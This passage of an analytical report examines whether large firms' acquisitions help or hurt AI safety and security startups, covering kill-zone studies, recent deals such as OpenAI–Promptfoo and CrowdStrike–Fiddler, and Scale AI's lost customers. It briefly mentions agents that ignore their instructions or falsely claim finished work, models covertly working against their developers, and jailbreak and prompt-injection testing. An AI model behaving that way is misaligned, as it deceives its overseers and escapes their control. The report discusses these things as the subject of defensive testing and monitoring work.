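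Kamepalli and colleagues looked for a kill zone around the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2016. They tracked early venture investment in similar startups as a share of all venture investment in software for three years before and after each purchase. That share fell by more than 40% in the three years after a purchase, and the number of venture deals fell by more than 20%. After 178 purchases of similar size by other firms, the share rose and the number of venture deals stayed roughly flat.

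The contrast is striking, but it is based on only nine purchases, so one or two unusual markets could account for much of the average. Investment was also falling before the purchases by Google and Facebook, so some of the later decline might have happened anyway.

Koski, Kässi and Braesemann (2026), in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, divided the startups in the Crunchbase database into 744 product markets and recorded when Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft or IBM first bought a company in each. Using data from 2002 to 2021, they compared markets where one of the six had bought a company with markets where none had. Their main matched comparison included 123 American and 76 European markets with a purchase.

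In the first five years after a purchase, the rate at which new companies appeared fell by more than 20% relative to the comparison markets, in both America and Europe. Venture funding in Europe fell by 56% relative to the comparison markets over the same period. In America, the markets that the giants entered had attracted more funding than the comparison markets before the purchases. In the sample with full ten-year records, they attracted significantly less from the fifth year on.

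The percentages for funding require caution because small markets with irregular funding can strongly influence the average. Koski and colleagues measured funding in logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so they counted a year without funding as a year with $1,000. A market's fall from $1 million to nothing therefore counts as a thousandfold drop, the same as a fall from $1 billion to $1 million.

Koski and colleagues judge that the two groups of markets were developing alike before the purchases, as the method requires. But in the American sample with full ten-year records, the funding lead of the markets the giants later entered was already shrinking before the purchases, although the estimates for those years are imprecise.

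Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, also found a clear fall in venture investment after several hundred purchases by Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. The effect became less harmful over time as the five firms developed more similar products and technologies and competed more with each other.

In *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, Affeldt and Kesler (2021) followed apps in Google's store after the same five firms bought competing apps between 2015 and 2019. Developers of the rival apps tended to innovate less on them and move their effort to apps in other markets, and fewer new apps entered the affected markets. Prices did not seem to change. Cheap apps seldom need venture money, so this is evidence about competition more than funding.

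### Why the findings disagree

The studies of venture funding examined different purchases and compared them with different things:

| Study | Purchases | Comparison | Venture funding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamepalli and colleagues | Nine by Google and Facebook, each above $500 million | 178 other large software purchases | Fell by over 40% in three years |
| Koski and colleagues | First purchase in each market by one of six giants | Markets where the six had bought nothing | Fell over five years or more |
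| Gugler and colleagues | Several hundred by five giants | Control groups | Fell, less so in later years |
| Prado and Bauer, as reported by ITIF | 392 by five giants | Industry segments without such a purchase | Rose briefly |
| Jin and colleagues | American startups bought in 2014–2016 | Areas around similar startups that stayed independent | Rose |

Some of the disagreement is about timescale. Koski and colleagues note that the increase Prado and Bauer found faded after a few quarters, while the decline they found themselves built up over years. Both could happen in the same market. A large acquisition attracts attention and money at first, but investors may later decide that the best company is gone or that its new owner is too strong to compete with.

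The choice of comparison probably matters more. Technology giants buy startups in fashionable markets, and funding falls when interest fades. Suppose a market normally attracts $100 million a year, a fashion raises that to $300 million, and Google then buys one of the startups. If the fashion passes and funding drops to $150 million, a comparison with quieter markets will show a 50% fall even if the purchase had no effect. Koski and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching markets on industry and on recent growth in the number of companies, but not on funding. Jin and colleagues dealt with the problem better by comparing areas that each contained a similar promising startup, although the purchases they studied came from only three years.

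A market's funding can also grow while falling behind that of other markets. Total venture funding in Koski's data grew by more than 25% a year. If the comparison markets grew at that rate, their funding tripled in five years. A market that fell 56% behind them would still have ended with about a third more funding than it started with.

Funding fell after purchases by Google and Facebook but not after the 178 others. Jin and colleagues found no such difference between the big platforms and other large buyers, so the buyer's identity may not explain it. The improvement that Gugler and colleagues observed suggests that competition between buyers is a better explanation than their size. A startup that only Google wants is in a weak position because it can't make Google bid against another buyer, such as Microsoft.

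Even within one market, a buyout can help some startups and hurt others. Teh, Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones*, modelled a dominant firm facing several startups. The startup it is likely to buy has more reason to enter the market. The others have less reason to enter, and they change what they work on. Facing fewer new competitors, the dominant firm may even shelve the technology it bought. Teh and colleagues conclude that regulators may do best by blocking some purchases and allowing others. If they are right, a study's result will depend partly on how many of the startups in its data had a realistic chance of being bought by the dominant firm.

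Koski and colleagues suggest another explanation for the decline in funding they found. Investors may have funded a group of similar companies because they hoped a giant would buy one, then stopped after it did because it no longer needed the others. The researchers could not distinguish this from a kill zone, since funding falls in both cases. The difference matters here because the prospect of a sale deters investment from the start in a kill zone, but attracts it under the other explanation.

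LSE's *New research suggests blanket bans on Big Tech acquisitions could reduce innovation* (2026) describes a model by Jane Olmstead-Rumsey and colleagues of how banning acquisitions by large platforms would affect overall welfare. They based it partly on the time American households spend on digital platforms. In the model, a ban slows growth at first because fewer people found companies, and might speed it up later as the platforms lose some of their dominance. They estimated that a ban would reduce welfare by 0.21% on net, so the benefit of people founding companies in the hope of being bought only slightly outweighed the harm from larger platforms.

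### When the buyer shuts the product down

Investors can profit from a sale that ends the startup's work. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma examined cases where a drug company buys a project to stop it.

Suppose a company earns $100 million from an existing drug. A startup has a competing drug that would cost $40 million to finish, after which each firm would earn $60 million. The startup would finish it, for a profit of $20 million. If the established company owned both drugs, it would earn $125 million from the pair, because the new drug would mostly take sales from the old one. The extra $25 million would not cover the $40 million needed to finish the new drug, so the company would stop the project. It would still pay up to $40 million for the startup to avoid losing that much in earnings to competition. Any price between $20 million and $40 million would leave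 both companies better off, but patients would not get the second drug.

An early draft of the paper tracked more than 35,000 drug projects. A purchased project was less likely to reach the market if it overlapped with the buyer's own products. According to Kamepalli and colleagues' summary of the published version, this was especially true if the buyer faced little competition and its patents had a long time left to run. Cunningham and colleagues did not study whether the chance of such a sale encourages people to start drug companies, but such a sale gives investors one more way to be repaid.

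This pattern may be much rarer in technology. A survey article in the Network Law Review cites a review of 409 purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple between 2009 and 2020, only a few of which could possibly fit it. The pattern is also harder to recognise in technology. A drug project either goes on to its next trial or doesn't, but a software product may close because its code now runs inside the buyer's product, or because the buyer only wanted the engineers.

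An AI developer that buys an evaluator usually has no competing evaluation business to protect, so the motive Cunningham and colleagues describe would be weak. The tests might still stop if the buyer moves the staff to other work. The investors would be paid either way, so a high sale price is not evidence that a safety product survived.

### When the results apply to safety companies

The case for entry for buyout is strongest when several firms would bid for the safety company, its product would keep its value under a new owner, and the thought of a sale doesn't put customers off.

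The number of bidders can decide whether an investment is worthwhile. The fund in the earlier example needed a price of about $67 million if the chance of a sale was 30%. Suppose the company would be worth $20 million on its own and $100 million to its best buyer. With no other bidder, an equal split of the $80 million difference gives a price of $60 million, and the fund doesn't invest. If a second firm would pay up to $90 million, the first must offer at least that, and the investment looks worthwhile. But this requires each firm to want the company for itself. Rasmusen thought entry for buyout would be discouraged if each firm would be content to see the other buy the company.

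Whether a product keeps its value after an acquisition depends on why customers buy it. A filter that blocks malicious inputs works just as well after a cloud provider buys it, and the provider can sell it to many more businesses. But if a company's value lies in its independence from AI developers, being bought by one destroys part of that value. The developer should therefore offer less, and investors who foresee this should pay less for their shares at the start.

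Customers may hold back because they expect to get the product free or more cheaply once a larger firm owns it, as in the kill-zone model, or because they fear that the new owner will shut it down or see their data. Either way, the startup has less revenue and a weaker position when it negotiates a sale. The problem is smaller if customers can install the product quickly and replace it easily, because they can benefit from it even if it stays independent for only a few months. A bank that needs a year to connect a monitoring tool to its systems has more reason to ask who will own the supplier in two years.

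AI security firms meet these conditions better than evaluators of catastrophic risk do, so the encouraging results of Eisfeld and of Jin and colleagues apply more readily to them. Security tools also depend less than social networks on how many other people use them, which removes one of the main causes of a kill zone. It is less clear whether the results apply to interpretability firms. Acquisitions raised funding most in areas with few startups, which describes interpretability, and in areas with many past acquisitions or a lot of venture investment, which so far describes it less well.

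Koski and colleagues' data also stop in 2021, which is old by the standards of AI. They mention Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz and the newer licence-and-hire deals, but their figures don't cover them. Licence-and-hire deals could change the results considerably. In Rasmusen's example, the entrant profits because the established firm has to buy the whole company to get what it wants. A licence-and-hire deal weakens the entrant's bargaining position and may return only what investors put in, as Amazon's deal with Adept did.

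## Who has bought safety and evaluation companies since 2024

Companies that sell AI security tools to businesses have found buyers repeatedly since 2024, mostly among established cybersecurity firms. No sale of a company that mainly evaluates catastrophic risk has come to light. By December 2026, at least 14 companies that tested, monitored or protected AI systems had agreed to a sale or seen a larger firm hire their founders or team:

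| Announced | Company | Main product | Buyer | Kind of buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Testing and protection of AI models | Cisco | Networking and security |
| 2025 | Protect AI | Security for AI models and applications | Palo Alto Networks | Security |
| 2025 | Context.ai | Analytics and evaluation of AI products | OpenAI (hire) | Large AI developer |
| 2025 | Invariant Labs | Security for AI agents | Snyk | Security |
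| 2025 | Humanloop | Tools for building and evaluating AI applications | Anthropic (hire) | Large AI developer |
| 2025 | CalypsoAI | Red teaming and protective filters | F5 | Networking and security |
| 2025 | Lakera | Filters against malicious inputs | Check Point | Security |
| 2025 | SPLX | Automated red teaming | Zscaler | Security |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | Testing and red teaming of AI applications | OpenAI | Large AI developer |
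| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | AI security and compliance | Anaconda | Software |
| September 2026 | Haize Labs | Red teaming, filters and monitoring | Beacon Software | Holding company |
| October 2026 | RagMetrics | Evaluation of AI applications | TrustScale | AI training and evaluation |
| November 2026 | Fiddler AI | Monitoring of AI agents | CrowdStrike | Security |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | Automated red teaming | CrowdStrike | Security |

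Security and networking firms made eight of the 14 deals. Large AI developers made three, but two of those were hires, and Promptfoo is the only company that a large developer agreed to buy outright.

Twelve different buyers made these acquisitions, so an AI security startup can reasonably hope for competing offers, although the count doesn't show that any two buyers bid for the same company. The pool of buyers may also shrink, because a security firm that bought a red-teaming tool last year has less reason to buy another this year unless the new one does something different.

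### Two purchases at the edge of the field

AI developers also bought two companies that protect data or ordinary software. In October 2026 Anthropic acquired Opaque Systems. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Opaque's technology as a way for AI systems to use sensitive data while the hardware protects it. A bank might want this before giving a model access to its accounts, but the technology doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

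Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own models for businesses and governments, announced on 13 November that it had completed its purchase of AISLE, a Prague company that uses AI to find and fix flaws in other people's software. It had signed a letter of intent in October. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* reports that AISLE claimed that month to have found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities addressed in a new release of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) reports that the price is undisclosed and that AISLE's 50-person team is joining a workforce of more than 800.

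AISLE is not a safety company, since its product tests software rather than AI systems. Its staff may still do safety work. Stanislav Fort, a co-founder, will lead AI security research at Cohere and help train its models. Adding both purchases to the list and counting Cohere as a large developer would raise the developers' share to five of 16 deals, nearly a third.

### Prices and outcomes

The companies fared very differently after their deals, and their investors probably did too:

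| Company | Money raised | Last reported valuation | Price | Product and team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context.ai | $3.5 million | – | Undisclosed | Products closed, founders joined OpenAI |
| Promptfoo | About $23 million | $86 million or $119 million | Undisclosed | Product to go into an OpenAI platform, open-source version to continue |
| Haize Labs | – | – | Undisclosed | Team became Beacon's research group |
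| RagMetrics | – | – | Undisclosed | Technology joined TrustScale's products, two executives joined its staff |
| Fiddler AI | $100 million | – | $400 million, reported | To become a CrowdStrike product |
| Dreadnode | At least $14 million | – | $95 million, reported | To support a CrowdStrike product, team to join a CrowdStrike lab |

Prices are known for only two of these six, Fiddler and Dreadnode. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, announced both purchases without disclosing what it was paying. The figures in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) come from the Wall Street Journal.

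Fiddler's reported price is four times the total that Fiddler had raised, as given in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). Its investors' return will be lower because founders and employees own part of the company. If investors held 60% and received that share of the price, they would get $240 million, or 2.4 times what they put in. Fiddler dates from 2018, so its earliest investors have waited up to eight years. Those who joined its $30 million round in January 2026 waited ten months for a buyer.

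Dreadnode's price of $95 million is close to the $100 million sale in the worked example, but its investors' return could be quite different. The fund in the example paid $4 million for 20% of the company. At Dreadnode's price, that stake would return $19 million, almost five times its cost. Dreadnode raised $14 million in early 2025, and if that money also bought 20%, the same $19 million would be only 1.4 times the investment. A sale price can therefore be excellent for investors in a small first round but mediocre for those who invest a round later.

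Both calculations are somewhat generous, because the investors may be dividing less than the full price. CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash but partly in stock that it hands over as conditions are met, and buyers normally use such stock to keep founders and engineers from leaving. Neither deal had closed when CrowdStrike announced it, and CrowdStrike expects to complete both by the end of January 2027.

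#### What the security firms want

Ordinary security tools look for intruders and for faults in code that behaves predictably. Otto explains that an AI agent can hold valid credentials, use only approved tools and still make bad decisions, ignore its instructions or claim to have finished work it never did. To address this, CrowdStrike bought Dreadnode, which tests agents before they go into use, and Fiddler, which mainly monitors them in operation. Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attacks against an agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. Fiddler traces agents' decisions, flags changes in behaviour and keeps records that auditors can check.

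George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, wrote that security had meant keeping adversaries out and that "safety is the bigger opportunity". By safety he means letting a business run AI agents at full speed with a person able to stop them. That is a real safety problem, and a large security company now expects to make money from it, which is good news for founders working on it. But CrowdStrike's purchases are weak evidence of what anyone would pay for an evaluator of catastrophic risk.

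Smaller buyers have similar motives. Anaconda, which provides a platform that businesses use to develop AI software, bought Enkrypt AI to add security, governance and compliance features, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). TrustScale (2026) says it bought RagMetrics' technology and intellectual property. It already sold evaluation services and wanted a cheaper product, which uses one AI system to judge another's output, for low- and moderate-risk uses. In such a purchase, the money goes to the selling company, and its shareholders get what remains after its debts are paid.

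### OpenAI's agreement to buy Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test AI applications. A developer lists the prompts to try, the expected outputs and the scoring rules in a file. The software then runs the prompts through one or more models and grades the answers using fixed rules or an automated grader (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026). The developer can repeat the tests after an update to check for changes. Promptfoo also attacks applications with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in the material a model reads.

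Promptfoo's basic software is open source, so anyone can inspect, copy and modify it. The company had 23 staff and also had a commercial platform for larger customers. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* (Webster and D'Angelo) reports that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it.

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, a platform where businesses create and run AI agents. Frontier would include automated red teaming as standard, along with reports that help customers document their testing for regulators. The purchase was subject to the usual closing conditions.

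OpenAI's motive was largely commercial. Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents*, argued that big companies already refuse to deploy agents without red teaming and compliance monitoring. He also argued that a platform lacking these features will face slower sales and closer scrutiny, and that its seller can either buy them or lose customers. On this account, Promptfoo's value to OpenAI depended on how many more businesses would sign up for Frontier, and any improvement in the testing of OpenAI's own models would have been a bonus.

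#### The promises

OpenAI said it would keep developing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo said that Promptfoo would remain open source, that the team would keep serving existing customers, and that the software would still work with models from many providers.

Customers who use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' depend on that last promise, which does not appear in OpenAI's own announcement. Neither announcement gave an end date for the promises or named anyone who could enforce them. The open-source code offers some protection. If OpenAI lost interest, other programmers could copy the existing version and maintain it, though without the 23 people who knew it best.

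#### Two valuations and no price

OpenAI did not disclose the price it agreed to pay, so nobody outside the deal can calculate the investors' return. The company's value before the sale is also uncertain, because news reports cited two different figures from the data provider PitchBook.

Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, reports that Promptfoo was valued at $86 million after an $18.4 million round in July 2025. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts the valuation at about $85.5 million for the same round, including the money raised. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* and Security Boulevard both give $119 million.

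The lower figure has better support. Security Boulevard connects its $119 million to a $22 million round in 2025, but Willkie (2026), the law firm that advised the lead investor on both the round and the sale, puts the round at $18.4 million. CRN describes the $22 million as the total Promptfoo had raised, which is close to Sacra's total of $23.4 million, including a $5 million seed round from 2024. Security Boulevard probably mistook the total for a single round. That would not explain where the $119 million came from, and PitchBook may have revised its estimate.

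The difference could decide whether the July 2025 investors made a profit on the sale. This example assumes a sale price of $110 million, chosen only for illustration, and a standard liquidation preference for these investors. If their $18.4 million bought shares in a company worth $85.5 million, they owned 21.5% and would collect $23.7 million, a gain of 29% in eight months. If the company was worth $119 million, they owned 15.5%, which would be worth only $17 million at the assumed sale price, so they would use their preference to take back $18.4 million and make no profit.

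Zane Lackey of Andreessen Horowitz, which led Promptfoo's seed round and joined the later one, said the firm had believed early that AI security would become critical and that Promptfoo had validated the idea "in a big way". Investors usually speak positively when a sale is announced. Lackey didn't say that his firm had invested because it expected a developer to buy Promptfoo, so his comment doesn't settle whether the prospect of a sale attracted the investment.

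The speed of the sale is more informative. Insight Partners, the lead investor in July 2025, had a buyer for its shares by March 2026, years sooner than it could have expected a stock market listing. That would matter to an investor worried about a fund's ten-year term, whatever the price was.

### Beacon's purchase of Haize Labs

Haize Labs had closer ties to the large developers than Promptfoo did, but Beacon, a company that owns campground software, bought it. Leonard Tang started Haize in New York in 2024. It did red teaming and built safeguards with the developers of the most advanced models, and sold larger businesses a platform for evaluating and monitoring their AI. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Scott, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Air Canada, Deloitte and Epic Games among the organisations Haize had helped.

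Beacon Software announced its purchase of Haize on 17 September 2026 without disclosing the terms (Dina, 2026, *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*). Beacon, based in Toronto, buys small, profitable software companies in neglected industries and adds AI to their products. It raised $225 million in June 2026. By September it owned 45 companies, which served more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, and was buying about one company a week.

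Haize's staff became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group. Tang leads it as vice-president of AI research, and his co-founder Steve Li moved with him. The group will lead development of the AI system that Beacon installs across its companies, and its first priority is infrastructure that all of them can reuse. Nilam Ganenthiran, Beacon's chief executive, said the hard part was making AI reliable enough for small businesses to depend on every day, and that this was "exactly what Haize does".

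Scott reports that Haize's work for family restaurants and immigration law firms was part of its appeal to the buyer. Haize had helped such small businesses for free, so a programme with no direct revenue seems to have helped sell the company.

An evaluator can stay independent of AI developers after a sale and still do much less evaluation. Beacon does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic and has no advanced model of its own to protect, so the sale should not trouble someone who objects only to developers owning their testers. But Beacon has given the team a large new job inside its own businesses, which leaves less time for attacking the most capable models.

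Beacon's purchase of Haize also widens the range of possible buyers. Few investors in 2024 would have expected an owner of campground software to buy a red-teaming startup. Outsiders can't tell whether Haize's investors made a profit or accepted what they could get, because they don't have a sale price, a funding total or an earlier valuation.

### Developers that hired the team

OpenAI and Anthropic each hired evaluation specialists in 2025. Context.ai, founded in 2023 by former Google employees Henry Scott-Green and Alex Gamble, made software that analysed how people used a company's AI product and how well the underlying model answered them. The software grouped and labelled conversations so that developers could spot patterns. McKay reports in *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* that both founders joined OpenAI to build evaluation tools and that Context.ai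 planned to wind down its products.

Context.ai had raised $3.5 million from GV, a venture firm backed by Google's parent company, and Theory Ventures. The terms of its deal with OpenAI are undisclosed. Context.ai had about six employees in mid-2023, and McKay could not find out whether all the staff would move to OpenAI.

Anthropic similarly hired the team from Humanloop, whose software helped businesses build and evaluate applications based on language models.

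For a developer, hiring a company's staff can have advantages over acquiring the company. OpenAI wanted people who knew how to build evaluations. It did not need Context.ai's dashboards or its customers, who had to find another supplier. Investors in such a company cannot count on a buyer paying for years of product development, because the buyer may not want the product. Promptfoo was harder to replace by hiring a few people, because a quarter of the largest American companies already used its software and OpenAI could offer Frontier to the same customers.

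### Catastrophic-risk evaluators remain unsold

Haize and Dreadnode probably came closest to catastrophic-risk evaluation, because red teaming uses some of the same methods, but both mainly sold reliability or security. The best-known specialists were still independent in late 2026. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes all four as independent evaluators. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Irregular was looking for new investors in September.

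The lack of sales is weak evidence that such companies can't be sold, because so few of them have shares to sell. METR and Transluce are non-profits. If the reports of its talks with OpenAI are right, Goodfire could have sold for billions of dollars and chose not to. That leaves Apollo, Irregular and perhaps a few others. If two companies each had a 20% chance of being sold each year, there would be a 41% chance that neither had been sold after two years.

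Investors therefore have almost no evidence for estimating what a developer, or any other buyer, would pay for a company that evaluates catastrophic risk. They can cite OpenAI's interest in Goodfire, but Goodfire is mainly an interpretability company.

### Deals that nobody announces

A list of announced deals makes selling a safety company look easier than it is, because startups seldom announce that they closed after failing to find a buyer, or that they are surviving on a few contracts without repaying their investors. Published prices are probably unrepresentative too, since disappointing sales tend to go undisclosed. Both of the known prices here are large enough to please the sellers.

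The list probably also understates the role of the large developers. A security company that buys a startup usually publicises the deal because it plans to sell the startup's product to its customers. A developer that hires a few engineers from an evaluator has no product to advertise, and the evaluator may prefer not to mention their departure. Since developers made two of their three known deals by hiring, they may well have made others that were never made public.

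Purchases of AI companies were becoming more common among security deals generally. Kovacs writes that SecurityWeek, a trade publication, tracked 426 mergers and acquisitions in 2025. Only 13 of them (3%) involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

Estimating an investor's chances requires a count of the safety companies that raised money, and no reliable count seems to exist. The fund in the worked example needed at least a 20% chance of a $100 million sale. The 14 deals would meet that standard if investors had backed 70 such companies and every deal had brought in $100 million. If investors had backed 200, the rate would be 7%. Some of the 14, very likely including Context.ai, must also have sold for far less than $100 million.

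## How purchases by large AI developers change the prospects of the remaining companies

OpenAI's agreement to buy Promptfoo in March 2026 could help or hurt the other companies that sell testing. It showed investors that a large developer would buy such a company, but it also gave OpenAI less reason to buy another. OpenAI planned to make Promptfoo's tests a standard part of its own platform, which could take some customers away from separate tools and drive others towards them. Nobody seems to have measured the combined effect. The best evidence on how customers react comes from a related business, data labelling, where Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in 2025.

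### What investors learn from a sale

Promptfoo was the first testing company that a large developer is known to have agreed to buy outright, and a first purchase can considerably change an investor's estimate of the chance that other testing companies will be bought. Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that large developers buy 30% of testing companies or 5%. The investor then estimates a company's chance of such a sale at 17.5%, just below the 20% that the fund in the worked example needed. If a developer buys the one testing company this investor has been following, the estimate for the others rises to about 26% and the fund can invest.

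News of a purchase is weaker evidence if the investor has been following ten such companies, because there is a 40% chance that at least one of them would find a buyer even if developers rarely bought such companies. In that case, the estimate rises to only about 23%.

The fund also needed a sale price of about $100 million, and the amount OpenAI paid for Promptfoo is unknown. OpenAI's reported talks about buying Goodfire may have impressed investors more. Either effect could be brief, because the increase in venture funding that Prado and Bauer found after purchases by technology giants faded within a few quarters.

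### Whether the next buyer disappears

A developer that owns a good testing tool has little use for a second one that does the same job. Losing that developer as a bidder can lower the price of a similar company even when other developers are still interested. In the earlier example, losing the second bidder cut the price from at least $90 million to $60 million, less than the fund needed. If OpenAI would have been the second bidder for some other testing company, its purchase of Promptfoo could have prevented that company from getting funding.

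A purchase can also create buyers for the remaining companies. If businesses come to expect red teaming as a standard part of any platform for AI agents, OpenAI's competitors will need something similar, and buying a company is faster than building a product. Security firms seem to have behaved this way, since several bought AI security companies within months of each other in 2025. A firm that owns one tool may still buy another that does a different job, as CrowdStrike's two purchases show.

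As of December 2026, no other large developer is known to have bought a testing company. Nine months is a short time to judge by, but Google, at least, may not need to buy one.

### Testing built into a developer's platform

Google and OpenAI already supply evaluation tools to businesses that build on their models, according to Sacra's *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals*. Google's platform has more than 20 ready-made measures. A team can write test cases, check its agents and compare results without leaving the software it already uses or getting another supplier approved. Sacra expects these tools to take the simple work, while separate vendors keep customers who use several developers' models, need better automated graders or want to monitor products in use.

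This forecast comes from an analyst firm and includes no figures for lost sales. Google built its tools without buying Promptfoo, and OpenAI had its own evaluation product, so separate vendors would have faced free or cheap competition even without the purchase. The purchase matters only to the extent that it made OpenAI's tools better or got them to customers sooner.

Customers who use several developers' models could leave a testing company after one of those developers buys it. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* notes that Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google and many others, so these customers have no technical reason to leave. But a bank that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's may not want OpenAI to own the test. Sacra predicts that some of this business will go to Protect AI, SPLX or Noma Security.

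Protect AI and SPLX now belong to large security firms. Their products are still neutral between AI developers, but any extra sales this brings would go to the security firms. Startups would benefit indirectly if those sales led security firms to buy more startups.

A simple example shows when the neutral vendors come out ahead. Suppose 100 businesses of equal size each pay for one testing tool, and 20 of them use Promptfoo. After the purchase, every business that uses only OpenAI's models switches to OpenAI's built-in tests, and every other Promptfoo customer leaves for a neutral vendor:

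| Businesses that use only OpenAI's models | Neutral vendors' customers before | Neutral vendors' customers after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 80 | 70 |

The neutral vendors gain only if businesses tied to OpenAI account for a smaller share of the market than Promptfoo held. Even this comparison favours the neutral vendors, because it assumes that Promptfoo loses all its customers who use several developers' models. Neither share is public. Promptfoo's basic software is free, so its share of paying customers was probably much smaller than its share of users.

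### The customers who left Scale AI

Scale AI mainly sold data labelling. It paid people, some with doctorates, to write and annotate the examples that developers use to train their models, and one annotation could cost up to $100. Scale also tested models, but most of its revenue came from supplying human trainers to AI developers, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

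In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its value in 2024. Scale's other customers included Meta's main competitors in AI, which often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products to work on. Reuters' sources said these companies feared that Meta would learn about their research plans.

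News reports from that month named four customers that were leaving or pulling back:

| Customer | What it was reported to be doing | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planning to cut ties and already talking to Scale's competitors | Had wanted more suppliers for over a year |
| OpenAI | Phasing out its work with Scale | Had begun before Meta's deal |
| Microsoft | Backing away | Declined to comment |
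| xAI | Looking to leave | Reported by a single source |

Google's case is the best evidence that customers left Scale because of concerns about its independence. Google was Scale's largest customer and had already started looking for other suppliers, but Reuters' sources said Meta's deal led it to seek a way out of all its key contracts with Scale. The contracts' terms allowed it to leave quickly.

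OpenAI is a much weaker example, although Siegel Singh names it beside Google as a company that left Scale to protect its information. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and lacked the expertise OpenAI now needed. OpenAI's account was not entirely consistent, because its finance chief had said days earlier that the company would keep working with Scale. But Reuters' sources also said OpenAI had decided several months before the deal to pull back.

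#### How much business moved

Google is the only departing customer with published spending figures. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025.

Before the deal, Scale expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that, according to Scale, actual sales were just under $1 billion. Losing Google's whole budget for Scale would explain only about a fifth of the gap. The original forecast may have been too optimistic, and Scale had other problems. In July 2025 it laid off 200 employees, 14% of its workforce, and said it had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* adds that Scale had left private emails and customers'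 confidential training materials exposed, which gave customers a reason to leave unrelated to Meta.

Scale's revenue still grew by about 15% in 2025, but Meta's purchases may have made up for some of the business Scale lost from other customers. Meta planned to buy at least $450 million of Scale's products a year for five years, or more than half of Meta's yearly AI spending if that was lower, according to a Forbes report relayed in TheFly's *Meta to pay Scale AI at least $450M per year*. The $450 million is almost half of Scale's 2025 revenue. Scale has not published its sales to other customers, which would show more clearly how many it lost.

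Scale disputes that it lost its independence. Its finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC (2025) in November that it still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies", but he would not name them. Google, OpenAI and xAI were not among the customers on its website. Meta had no voting power, and Cinelli said the data business had grown every month since the deal. Still, Scale has shifted from data labelling towards building AI applications for businesses and governments. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the applications business was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months.

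Scale's competitors described a rush of new customers. The head of Turing said developers had realised that "neutrality is no longer optional", and the head of Handshake said demand had tripled overnight. Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of 2025. These companies had an obvious interest in telling customers that Scale was no longer safe to use. Labelbox's forecast looks especially doubtful because it is at least as much as Google had planned to spend with Scale that year, and several other firms were competing for the same money.

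#### What Scale's experience means for testing companies

Scale's investors did well despite the lost customers. Reuters described the deal as a boon for investors such as Accel and Index Ventures, and for current and former employees. Scale had $1 billion on its balance sheet five months after Meta invested $14.3 billion, which suggests that most of the money went to its shareholders. A venture fund choosing between two testing startups might conclude that selling to a developer can be very profitable even if customers then leave, and that the startup that stays independent may pick up those customers.

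Businesses that use testing tools probably have less reason to leave an acquired supplier than Google had to leave Scale. A bank testing its chatbot isn't building a model to compete with OpenAI's, so it has fewer secrets to protect from OpenAI. A developer that lets an outside evaluator study an unreleased model is in much the same position as Google. If OpenAI bought an evaluator that also tested Anthropic's models, Anthropic would very likely look for another one. The remaining evaluators would gain customers, although Anthropic could also do more of the testing itself, as some developers tried to hire their own data labellers after the Scale deal.

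### What licence-and-hire deals pay

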